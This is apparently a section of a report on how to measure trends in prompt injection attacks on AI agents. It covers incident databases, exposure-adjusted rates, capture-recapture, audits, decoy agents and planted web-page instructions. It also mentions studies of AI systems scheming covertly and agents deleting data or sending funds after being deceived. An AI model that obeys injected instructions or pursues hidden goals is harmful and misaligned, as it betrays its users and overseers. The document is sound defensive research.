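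Growth measured from 2022 would also look steeper than it was if volunteers submitted, or editors processed, fewer reports than usual that year. For example, if the database recorded only two-thirds of what it normally would have in 2022, the growth to 2024 would really be 50%, not 125%. Yearly submission counts would help to settle this, but the published totals don't include them.

The totals for past years also keep changing as editors add incidents to them, so a chart printed in one year may not match the database in the next. Our World in Data warns of this in both *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), which covers 2012 to 2025, and the previous edition, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which stops at 2024. Both editions take their numbers from Stanford University's AI Index, which takes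 them from AIID, so charts from all three sources show the same series.

Even a perfect version of this series would be a poor measure of prompt injection. Booth notes that since 2023, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered those linked to autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. If the number of harmful injections had doubled between 2024 and 2025, the total would hardly have changed.

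### A sevenfold rise without attackers

Wang and colleagues' catalogue, ROGUE-AI, is closer to the subject because it contains only failures of AI agents. It also separates incidents that involved an attacker from those that didn't. The yearly pace in the table assumes that the 2026 figures cover ten full months.

| | 2025 | First ten months of 2026 | Yearly pace in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
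| With an attacker | 50 | 59 | 71 | 1.4 times |
| Without an attacker | 13 | 77 | 92 | 7.1 times |
| All incidents | 63 | 136 | 163 | 2.6 times |

The modest growth in incidents with an attacker, which include the injections, is very weak evidence about crime, because 88 of the 109 are attacks that researchers demonstrated on products. The frequency of demonstrations depends on how many researchers are looking and what they are allowed to publish. The equation doesn't apply to demonstrations because they don't result from ordinary use. The two injections that did harm in the wild are too few to show a trend in either direction.

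The way the team searched could account for part of the sevenfold rise in incidents without an attacker. The searches covered both years, but the 2025 stories were older by the time of the later searches. Search engines tend to favour recent pages, and people delete old posts. The team also includes events by the date of their first report, so an accident from December 2025 that its victim first described in January would probably count towards 2026.

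For this to explain the whole rise, the searches must have found only about one in seven of the 2025 incidents they would have found had those incidents happened a year later. They must also have missed far more accidents than attacks, since the number of attacks hardly grew. That is possible to some extent, because a security researcher's write-up usually stays on a company's website, while a programmer's complaint about a deleted folder may disappear in a week. But a loss of six in seven seems too large. Rerunning the team's fixed queries in a year would show how many of the 2026 incidents had become hard to find.

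AI companies' own disclosures may account for another part of the rise. In the catalogue, 27 of the incidents from company tests and threat reports had no attacker. Even if all 27 were first reported in 2026, the other incidents without an attacker would have risen from 13 in 2025 to 50 in ten months of 2026, a yearly pace of 60, or 4.6 times the 2025 figure. So these disclosures can't explain the whole rise either.

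Greater use and greater attention could together explain the rest. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025. If the use of agents also quadrupled from 2025 to 2026, visibility would need to grow by a factor of only 1.8 to produce a sevenfold rise in reported incidents at a constant rate. Visibility could easily have grown that much after July 2025, when journalists and users learned what such an accident looks like from news coverage of the deletion of a Replit customer's database.

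Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Anthropic's products appear in 53 of the 199 incidents, OpenAI's in 50 and Microsoft's in 11. Wang and colleagues think these counts mostly reflect exposure and visibility, meaning the size and openness of each company's user base. Ranking the companies' safety by these counts would be the same mistake as reading the growth from 63 to 136 as a rise in risk.

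### Separate trends for harm and exposure

Mengesha and colleagues borrow their way of dealing with this problem from epidemiology, where researchers also have to study harm in populations whose size they don't know. An analyst begins with a question that has four parts, which the team abbreviates as SORT:

- Subject: who or what is at risk
- Opportunity: what exposes them to the harm
- Risk event: the harm to be counted
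- Timeframe: the period in which to count it

The question then takes the form "Among [subjects] that [have the opportunity], how many [risk events] per [timeframe]?" To write it down, the analyst must choose a unit of exposure and define harm before looking at the numbers.

The analyst next estimates harm and exposure separately in two periods. The best evidence is a direct measurement from an authoritative source. If there isn't one, the analyst combines partial sources, such as a survey and a company's user numbers. If those don't exist either, the analyst asks experts for a plausible range, and gives no estimate if they can't narrow it enough.

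Dividing harm by exposure gives the harm per unit of exposure in each period. The two trends then determine the class:

| Harm per unit of exposure | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is unknown, or too small to distinguish from no change, the question is unclassifiable. In the invented case where reports tripled, the version in which exposure grew 1.5 times is escalating. The two versions in which exposure grew fourfold are mitigating, even though the number of victims rose in both. Mengesha and colleagues stress that the classes don't measure the absolute amount of harm, which can still be high when the class is "mitigating".

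Because the estimates are rough, the analyst also states how far off each one might be. Software then draws thousands of possible values within those limits and counts how often each class comes up. This matters in close cases. If reports have tripled, visibility hasn't changed and exposure has grown between twofold and eightfold, the rate could be anywhere from 0.375 to 1.5 times its old level. Giving only the middle estimate of 0.75 would hide the possibility that the rate rose.

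### Chatbots, self-harm and cyberattacks

The team's main example concerns conversations in which people in the US seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The team estimated that these conversations tripled from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, grew by a factor of about 1.7, from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm per conversation therefore fell to a little over half its old level, and the team classified the trend as mitigating. Its software gave that class a weight of 59%, against 32% for unclassifiable and 10% for escalating.

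This result is much more informative than a count of news stories, but it depends heavily on figures OpenAI published on how often its models gave a desirable answer in difficult conversations of this kind. From these, the team estimated that 60% of ChatGPT's answers were undesirable until July 2025 and 8% from October. It applied those shares to every chatbot and multiplied them by the number of conversations to get the harm. The fall in harm per conversation therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's assessment of its own models. The software could not take this into account because it drew the harm and exposure figures independently.

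The team could not classify cyberattacks. It asked how many of the financial companies with at least 1,000 employees that criminals attacked with the help of AI suffered data breaches. It used reports from the telecommunications company Verizon, which collects breach data from investigators, insurers and police. Between the two periods, recorded breaches at large financial companies fell from 117 to 50, while breaches in the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Verizon didn't know the company's size in most of the sector's cases, and the organisations that supply its data change from year to year, so the fall at large companies may not reflect any change in crime.

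The team had even less data on exposure. It needed the number of attacks, including those that failed and those that no one noticed. Counting large financial companies instead would have been easy, but their number hardly changes and doesn't measure how often anyone attacks them. The team also had no source that separated breaches by whether the attacker had used AI.

### The same question for injection

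A question about injection in the same form might read, "Of the sessions each calendar year in which an AI agent with access to a company's mail or files reads content from outside the company, how many lead to harm because the agent obeys an instruction in that content?"

Each part excludes something that might otherwise inflate the count. The agent has to obey an instruction in outside content, which excludes the Instagram takeovers, at least on Meta's account of them. There also has to be harm, which excludes EchoLeak and the planted instruction file. The analyst would still have to decide in advance whether a leak counts as harm if nobody has yet used the data. It would be sensible to count it whenever the data concern identifiable people.

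Another, equally useful rate would define the opportunity as a session in which the agent reads injected text. It would measure how well agents resist attacks, because it would leave out how often attackers try.

There is too little evidence today to answer the first question. The software that Mengesha and colleagues use to search incident databases does not report a trend if either period has fewer than three matching cases, and ROGUE-AI has only two harmful injections across both years. Outsiders also don't know the number of agent sessions, although the companies that run the agents could count them.

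Researchers might be able to measure a narrower rate for open-source projects, because many keep their automation settings, release records and strangers' posts in public. They could ask how many of the projects that let an AI agent read such posts suffered an unauthorised release in which an injection played a part. To find out, they could count the projects from their settings and look for suspicious releases in the package records, as they did with Cline. The resulting rate would not apply to the building firm's email.

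### An index of incidents and use

Trout and colleagues compared the growth of AI incidents in general with the growth of AI use. They wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. No single source provides one, so they combined several data series and set each to 1 in its first year.

The incident index averages generative AI cases in AIID, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about their enforcement, such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index averages the number of Gemini and ChatGPT users, messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text that models process, and business spending on access to models, which is counted twice. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold each year, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by about 80%.

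The team then recalculated the ratio, leaving out one or two series at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. In the exception, the incident index contained only the companies' own figures, which were incomplete for 2023. No single source is therefore responsible for the result.

Leaving out sources can't reveal a bias that most of them share. The true rate could have stayed the same only if visibility had dropped to about a fifth of its 2023 level in two years. That is a large drop, but the team itself suspects that under-reporting in AIID is growing. The companies' figures have the opposite bias, because a company that invests more in detection will ban more accounts even if its users behave no worse. These figures also include harm that the company prevented.

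The size of the decline depends greatly on which numbers are compared. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about an eighth, while the main index fell by more than half in an average year. An advantage of the OpenAI comparison is that both numbers describe the same product, although better detection may have hidden some real improvement. AIID's cases divided by business spending fell by more than 90%, because spending grew 25-fold.

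Trout and colleagues describe the finding as directional and point out that three yearly values can't establish a statistical trend. The finding is even less useful for prompt injection, because the incident index counts copyright lawsuits and banned accounts as well as hijacked agents, and the usage index mostly measures chatting, which exposes people to few injections. Use of agents that read strangers' text and can act on it may have grown much faster than AI use as a whole. If so, the overall ratio could improve while the risk from injection got worse.

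### Signs of a real rise

No source measures the rate of prompt injection directly, so the most convincing evidence of a rise would be an increase across several measures that err in different ways. Each measure below can produce a false alarm.

| Sign of a real rise | What could imitate it |
|---|---|
| More incidents by the date they happened, after a correction for late reports | Reports start to arrive sooner |
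| More incidents from a fixed set of sources | The sources change their staff, customers or software |
| More confirmed harm as well as more demonstrations | Investigators begin to look for injection |
| More incidents in channels that the press doesn't drive | A new law or a new kind of insurance takes effect |

**Date of the event.** Suppose a database had recorded 60 injections from 2025 by April 2026 and, as late reports came in, 100 by April 2027. By April 2027 it had also recorded 75 injections from 2026. The 2026 injections have had a year less to be reported, so the drop from 100 to 75 doesn't show that injections fell. If late reports follow the same pattern, the count for 2026 will reach 75 × 100 ÷ 60, or 125, by April 2028, which is 25% more than the 2025 count.

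That correction fails if reporting has become faster. If the database now receives 90% of its cases by the first April instead of 60%, the eventual total for 2026 will be about 83, which means injections have fallen. An analyst can check for this by comparing how quickly cases arrived in each year. Mengesha and colleagues use a simpler method for late reports, which is to ignore the latest three months. Three months would have been too short for the unauthorised release of Cline, which took more than five months to enter AIID.

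**Fixed sources.** An analyst who searches the same publications with the same queries every year won't mistake a change in the search for a change in the incident rate, as could happen with the Kosovo entries in AIID. But the count can still change when the incident rate hasn't. A publication can hire a reporter who covers AI security, a security company can double its number of customers and so detect twice as many attacks, and the software that sorts the articles can change, as it did at the OECD's monitor in November 2024. Dividing the cases by the number of articles or customers removes some of these effects. A fixed list can also hide a real rise, because sources chosen in 2025 will miss victims who write somewhere new in 2027.

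If only demonstrations increase, the most likely explanation is that more researchers are working on injection. An increase in confirmed harm is better evidence of a rising incident rate, but there are so few cases that the increase could be due to chance. Suppose confirmed cases rise from two one year to six the next. Even if the true rate hadn't changed, at least six of the eight cases would fall in the second year about 14% of the time. A rise from 20 to 60 would almost never happen by chance.

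Better investigation could also make harm appear to rise. Suppose investigators check 20 invoice frauds for an injection in the first year and find two. In the second year, with better logs, they check 100 and find ten. Confirmed cases have grown fivefold, but the share of checked cases that involved an injection is 10% in both years. Investigators would therefore need to publish how many cases they checked as well as how many involved an injection. They should also count campaigns and victims separately, because 500 affected firms could be the work of one attacker or of 500.

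Autonomous vehicles show how useful a mandatory reporting channel outside the press can be. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, whether or not a journalist notices them. Mengesha and colleagues found that reports of crashes causing injury or property damage nearly doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the distance driven more than tripled, from about 57 million miles to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The 2025 mileage is partly an extrapolation, but the team's software still gave a weight of 91% to the class "mitigating", far more than in the self-harm case.

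For injection, the nearest equivalents are breach notices and insurance claims. A new law can suddenly increase the number of either. A jump in official reports after New York's reporting duty or the EU's postponed rules take effect could therefore reflect the new rules rather than more incidents. Insurance claims can also be hard to compare over time because policies change. According to Trout and colleagues, as of March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to the risks of AI agents was still in policies that neither mention nor exclude those risks. A claim for a hijacked assistant might now be recorded under cyber insurance. Once insurers sell separate cover for agents, the same loss would be recorded as an AI claim, so AI claims would rise even if losses did not.

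Growth in use could produce all four signs at once. If companies run four times as many agents and nothing else changes, there will be four times as many incidents by every measure. Total harm rises in that case but the incident rate does not, and a figure for exposure is needed to tell the two apart.

Where that figure is missing, it can help to compare injections with other failures of the same agents. An email assistant that gets more use will have more opportunities both to follow an attacker's instructions and to delete the wrong folder by mistake. If reports of harmful injections grew much faster than reports of accidents with no attacker, in the same sources, greater use would be unlikely to explain the difference. The comparison would still mislead if developers had fixed the accidents first, or if one famous attack had made journalists look for injections in particular. In ROGUE-AI,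 however, accidents grew about five times as fast as attacks and demonstrations.

### When falling reports mislead

A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. Suppose reported injections drop from 60 to 45 while exposure stays the same. If the share of incidents that get reported has halved, the incident rate has risen by half. That share could drop because companies keep shorter logs, because journalists lose interest, or because criminals switch from draining cryptocurrency wallets to copying files. The count in the OECD's monitor could also fall if its software became better at merging duplicate entries, which would make the record more accurate but wouldn't mean fewer incidents had occurred.

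The same arithmetic applies if use falls. After a frightening attack, the most careful companies might stop their agents from reading outside email. If exposure halves and incidents fall by only a quarter, the rate for the remaining users is again 1.5 times what it was. Mengesha and colleagues would class this as "concentrating" and recommend measures to protect the people who are still exposed.

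Fewer incidents can also do more damage. Thirty thefts of $100,000 cost five times as much as 60 thefts of $10,000. Trout and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI generally, with fewer incidents per use but a rising maximum cost per incident. The same could happen with agents that can make payments or publish software, so a count of injections is incomplete without a measure of losses.

Yearly totals can miss a short wave of attacks. If criminals find a method that works in March and vendors block it in May, a quiet autumn may leave the year's total at its usual level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method compares whole periods and can't detect a spike that reverses within a single period. Monthly counts would show the spike, but with only a handful of confirmed injections a year, most months would have none.

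Finally, people may start classifying prompt injection cases as something else, such as stolen credentials or malicious packages. Reports of prompt injection could then fall to zero in a year when more agents than ever followed injected instructions.

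## Measuring the share that never gets reported

A change in the number of reports would be easier to interpret if anyone knew what share of real injections gets reported. Researchers who study deaths at sea, software faults and side effects of medicines have ways to estimate how many cases they miss. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for prompt injection.

### Comparing two lists

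Ecologists count fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and fishing again. If a quarter of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with lists. Suppose one database holds 30 harmful injections, another holds 40, and 12 cases appear in both. The first database caught 12 of the second one's 40, or 30%. If it also caught 30% of all the cases there are, the total is 100:

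Estimated total = cases on list A × cases on list B ÷ cases on both lists = 30 × 40 ÷ 12 = 100

Together, the two lists contain 58 different cases, so about 42 of the estimated 100 are on neither. The overlap is so small that the true total could be anywhere from about 65 to 130, even if chance is the only source of error.

The formula assumes that the lists are independent and, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, that every case is equally likely to be caught. AI incident databases don't meet either condition, because the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's monitor both rely mainly on news articles. Suppose journalists wrote about 100 of 1,000 harmful injections. One database picks up 30 of those 100, the other picks up 40, and 12 are in both by chance. The formula again gives 100, the number of injections that reached the press. It would still give 100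 however many more injections went undetected.

Famous cases lower the estimate further because both databases are likely to include them. If the databases shared 20 cases instead of 12, the estimated total would drop to 60.

Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicates among 602 candidate records for their catalogue of agent incidents, but they warn that duplicates can't show how many events nobody disclosed or found.

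In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied failures between people and AI agents, using AIID and the AIAAIC repository. (They are a different team from the one behind ROGUE-AI.) Among incidents with "agent" in the title, they found 20 in AIAAIC and 16 in AIID, with six in both. They concluded only that neither database was enough by itself. Applying the formula to their counts gives a total of about 53 such incidents, so the 30 distinct ones in the two databases would be more than half.

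Their wider search of the same databases found 979 records, of which only 29 were duplicates between the two. From those counts, the formula gives a very different estimate of more than 7,000 cases, which would mean the databases hold only about 13% of them. Much of the difference probably arises because AIAAIC accepts controversies that AIID would reject, so some cases could never appear in both. The team may also have missed some matches. Both problems shrink the overlap and inflate the estimate. Neither 53 nor 7,000 is a usable estimate of how many incidents there are.

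Lists that get their cases in different ways, such as insurance claims and breach notices, would suit the method better, but they could make the estimate too high. If firms that settle quietly with an insurer tend to avoid notifying anyone else, too few cases will appear on both lists. With three shared cases instead of 12, the example above would give an estimate of 400.

The lists may not overlap, in which case the simple formula divides by zero. *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (2019) deals with this problem in data on modern slavery, where some pairs of lists have no victims in common. With three or more lists, statisticians can estimate how strongly some of the lists depend on each other. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) combines several reporting systems, sorts incidents into groups and includes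 the number of deaths in each. A study of prompt injection could similarly group cases by type of agent and include the number of victims. However many lists there are, any estimate of the incidents missing from all of them depends on an assumption that researchers can't test from the lists.

### Auditing a random sample

An auditor can estimate how many AI assistants have been compromised, even if nobody has noticed a theft, by picking assistants at random and searching each one for signs of injection. If the auditor checks 300 assistants and finds no compromise, they can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. This is because, if 1% of all assistants had been compromised, the chance of picking 300 clean ones would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. When an audit finds no compromise, dividing 3 by the number of checks gives the approximate upper limit at 95% confidence.

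Wang and colleagues apply a similar rule to the incidents in ROGUE-AI that no model repeated. If none of 15 sessions ends in harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 20%, and if none of 30 does, it could be as high as about 11%. Their formula gives a slightly higher limit than the earlier rule, about 1.3% for 300 checks with no harm found.

The 1% limit holds only if the auditor would have recognised every compromise:

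| Share of compromises the audit would detect | Upper limit after 300 clean checks |
|---|---|
| All | 1% |
| Half | 2% |
| One in five | 5% |
| One in twenty | 20% |

To measure that share, someone could add test injections to copies of the logs and see how many the auditors find. If they find 40 of 50, the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%. Unfamiliar kinds of attack would still be harder to find than the tests. Two teams could also search the same logs separately and apply capture-recapture to their results. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses using capture-recapture when inspectors each miss some defects. But if both teams use the same detector, they will miss the same injections.

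If a million firms used the assistant, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 compromised firms, and the audit could not rule that out. To show that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000 clean checks, so random audits are much better at ruling out a common problem than a rare one. They also depend on firms agreeing to be checked, and a firm that suspects a breach may refuse.

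An audit that finds injections can measure what share of them were reported publicly, because the auditor can check whether each one was already public. If a large audit found 20 harmful injections and one had been reported, the estimated share would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1% to 25%. Even that wide range would rule out the possibility that most harmful injections become public.

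Wang, Zhu and colleagues did a small audit of this kind on their own search. They drew a random sample of 280 from the 2,775 database records that the search had left out, and found that 23 belonged in the study. If the rest were similar, the search missed about 230 incidents, give or take a hundred or so. Since it found 695, it would have caught roughly three-quarters of the relevant incidents in the databases. The check required reading 280 records, and other teams that search incident databases could easily copy it. It doesn't measure how many incidents never entered the databases.

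### Searching old logs with new detectors

A company that still has its agents' logs can search them again whenever researchers learn to recognise another kind of attack. The search can find and correctly date thefts that nobody noticed at the time. It can also show how good the company's original monitoring was. If the search confirms 20 injections and staff had noticed two of them when they happened, the company was detecting about 10% of the attacks it can now recognise.

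Estimating how many injections the new detector missed is harder. Suppose it flags 2,000 of a million old sessions, and human reviewers confirm 20 injections. The reviewers then read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions and find nothing. By the rule above, up to 0.1% of the unflagged sessions could still contain an injection, which is about 1,000 sessions on top of the 20 confirmed. To lower that limit to about ten, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 unflagged sessions.

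All of this depends on the company having kept logs that contain the text the agent read.

### Decoys and planted markers

Security teams sometimes leave bait for intruders, such as a fake password that triggers an alarm when anyone tries it. The building firm could put a fake invoice in its manager's mailbox, with a link that no genuine customer would open. If somebody opened it, the firm would know its files had been copied, even if the assistant's summaries had looked normal for months. It wouldn't know whether the thief had used an injection or a stolen password. Bait that only the assistant can reach, such as a file in a folder no one else uses, would help the firm tell which.

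Researchers could also run decoy agents, which read real email and web pages but control only fake files and accounts. They would have complete logs and know exactly how much outside content each agent had read, so they could calculate a rate from measured failures and exposure. But that rate would apply only to decoys. A fake company with no customers or history may attract only mass mailings, because a criminal who studies a target before writing to it would go elsewhere. If 500 decoy mailboxes went a year without a compromise, the yearly rate for mailboxes like them would be below about 0.6%, but the rate for a law firm with famous clients could be much higher.

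With planted markers, a researcher can detect injection failures without help from users or vendors. The researcher puts harmless text on a web page, asking any AI agent that reads it to visit a unique address, and counts the visits. Each visit by an agent is an injection failure in a real product. The count gives a failure rate only if the researcher also knows how many agents read the page. It is also weak evidence of harm, because a model that opens a link may still refuse to send someone's files. An ethics board might well object to the method, because the researcher is injecting instructions into other people's software without their permission.

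### Asking organisations

A survey can reach firms that noticed an injection and told nobody. If 40 of 1,000 firms say they found a harmful injection, and four of those 40 reported it publicly, about 10% of the noticed cases became public. Surveys can't count injections that the firms missed.

A survey's result depends heavily on who answers, what they are asked and who pays for it. In IBM's widely quoted *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, 13% of organisations reported a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8% didn't know whether they had had one. But all of the about 600 organisations in the sample had suffered a data breach of some kind, so the 13% doesn't apply to companies in general. The category is also much wider than prompt injection. IBM, which sponsored the study, sells security products.

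Mistaken yes answers distort a survey more when the thing being measured is rare. Suppose one firm in 1,000 has had a harmful prompt injection, and 1% of the others say yes by mistake, perhaps because they think a blocked phishing email counts. The measured rate would be about 1.1%, which is 11 times the true rate. Victims who mistakenly say no can't cancel this out, because there are so few victims.

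Estimates of money lost are even less reliable, as Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley showed in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011). Most people lose nothing to cybercrime and a few lose a great deal, so a handful of answers can determine the total. In a survey of 1,000 people, a single claim to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the estimate for a population of 200 million, and if that claim is exaggerated, nobody can report a negative loss to offset it.

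A useful survey would describe prompt injection in plain words instead of asking about "AI security incidents". It would ask how the firm knew that injected text was the cause, and follow up with every firm that said yes. The researchers should also publish how many firms declined to take part, since firms with something to hide may be among them.

### Collecting public posts

Some people who would never fill in an incident form will post a screenshot. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, used such posts to look for AI systems that covertly pursue goals their users or developers don't share, which is what "scheming" means here. It isn't prompt injection, but the method could be adapted. They searched X for posts that mentioned AI together with signs of scheming or alarm, and that included an image or a link to a shared chat. The search covered five months from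 12 October 2025:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Possibly relevant, according to a cheap language model | 183,420 |
| Scored at least 5 out of 9 for evidence by a stronger model | 895 |
| Separate incidents after merging duplicates | 698 |

On a test set of 52 posts, the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly more closely than the experts agreed with each other. Of the 698 incidents, 516 had the lowest qualifying score, which allows for partial evidence or some doubt about credibility. Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319 (4.9-fold), while the number of possibly relevant posts rose only 1.7-fold. The team acknowledges that wider use of agents or a change in what people post could explain some of the rise.

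The team also explains why its search missed incidents. Many users who see an AI system misbehave don't report it, professional developers may have to keep their work confidential, and less technical users may not realise they have seen anything unusual. The search also covered only one platform. The team thinks that the true rate is almost certainly higher, but that nobody can say by how much without the AI developers' internal monitoring data.

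Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that AIID held only a small fraction of their incidents. That fraction is an imperfect measure of visibility, because most of the incidents did little or no lasting damage and AIID's editors could have rejected many of them even if someone had submitted them. The comparison shows that news-based databases miss minor misbehaviour by agents, but not that they miss serious harm at the same rate.

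The method's main weakness for injection is that somebody has to see the agent fail, and the building firm's manager has nothing to photograph. A search for posts about hidden instructions would probably find many failed attempts, in which an agent spotted the text and warned its user.

The study also shows how hard it can be to match cases between lists. It describes an agent that was "social-engineered" into sending a stranger about $270,000 in cryptocurrency. ROGUE-AI includes what appears to be the same transfer, but lists the amount as $441,000 and the cause as an ordinary mistake with no attacker. Software comparing the entries by amount and cause would probably treat them as separate events.

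### What medicine and aviation can teach

Doctors have known for decades that most side effects of medicines go unreported. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006), Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found a median unreported share of 94%, with the middle half of the estimates between 82% and 98%. Researchers can estimate this share by searching intensively for side effects in a limited group of patients, then checking how many had been reported. A random audit of AI assistants would similarly search a sample for prompt injection incidents and check how many had been reported.

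The 94% figure can't be applied directly to prompt injection. If it were, the two harmful injections in ROGUE-AI would imply about 33 real cases, and the range from 82% to 98% would imply between 11 and 100. But these percentages come from doctors and nurses who had a patient in front of them and an established place to send a report. A firm that never notices a theft has no such visible sign of harm and no established place to report it. The share of injections that goes unreported could be much higher, or lower if most of them do something obvious, such as moving money.

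The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* notes that US law requires the aviation industry to report incidents. Pilots and others can also report problems voluntarily and confidentially to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. According to Kumar and colleagues, NASA merges reports of the same event but says that the reports can't show how often problems occur or establish a stable trend. A confidential scheme is good for learning how things go wrong, because people can describe their own mistakes. But nobody knows how many people kept quiet, so it can't measure the share of problems that gets reported.

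*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) recounts that aviation inspired AIID's founders, but no law requires anyone to report to AIID. Trout and colleagues recommend that the US adopt both mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database modelled on NASA's. The voluntary database might encourage a building firm to explain how a hidden instruction misled its AI assistant. Only mandatory disclosure could produce a nearly complete count, and that count would cover only severe incidents that somebody had noticed.

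The biggest difference between prompt injection and a drug or a worn-out engine part is that attackers can try to avoid discovery. They can read a published audit and change methods, or stay away from anything that looks like a decoy. Pustozerova and colleagues report experts' concerns that attackers could also target the reporting system, for example by flooding it with false reports or using genuine ones to learn which attacks still work.

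Attackers' attempts to avoid detection affect capture-recapture most, because an attacker who avoids one kind of detection will often avoid the others too, so careful attacks will be missing from every list. A random audit is affected less if the auditors choose the assistants after the period they are studying, since no attacker can know in advance which ones to avoid. But it still can't find an attack that has left no trace. A detection rate measured last year may also be too high for this year, so auditors would have to keep repeating their tests with new attacks.

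### Data that others could publish

Outsiders have to estimate many numbers that companies and authorities could simply count. The most useful publications would pair each count of injections with the number of cases in which one could have been found:

| Who has the data | Injections to count | What to divide by |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and vendors | Injected texts that agents read, and how many they obeyed | Sessions that read outside content, and how many of them anyone checked |
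| Insurers | Claims in which investigators found an injection | Policies in force, and claims that investigators checked for one |
| Regulators | Breach notices that give injection as the cause | All notices, and those whose cause remains unknown |

Developers and vendors could contribute the most because, as Ezell and colleagues note, they can collect comprehensive data about their own systems. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) found that none of the material it reviewed recorded enough to estimate how the chance of a failure changes from one attempt to the next. It proposes a standard record for each attempt, with a field to mark attempts that belong together. For prompt injection, such records would let analysts count failed attacks and group copies of the same malicious email. Vendors may not want competitors to see how many sessions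 they handle, but they could publish the rate and let an outside auditor check the totals. They would also need to publish on a fixed schedule, since otherwise they would mostly release figures from good months.

Regulators already receive reports that the public never sees. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine the reports that different authorities receive under the EU's AI Act. Authorities could publish yearly totals by cause without naming any company. An authority with access to both breach notices and insurance claims could also match them in confidence and publish only the overlap. Capture-recapture estimates could then use two lists that don't depend on the press.

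Allmendinger and colleagues couldn't tell whether an incident missing from a company's filings had cost the company nothing or had caused a loss that it never disclosed. Insurance claims would often show which, because insurers know what incidents cost. Trout and colleagues want insurers to pool incident data and to encourage or require forensic reports before they settle major claims. They also suggest that insurers report the number of policies in force and the share of premiums paid out in claims.

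Insurers could also check past claims for injections that were recorded as something else. Suppose an insurer has 20,000 invoice fraud claims from firms that use AI assistants, and it re-examines a random 500. If an assistant had obeyed hidden text in five of them, the insurer could estimate that about 200 of the 20,000 claims involved an injection, with a margin of error from roughly 65 to 460. The building firm's claim, if filed as an ordinary false invoice, could be one of them.
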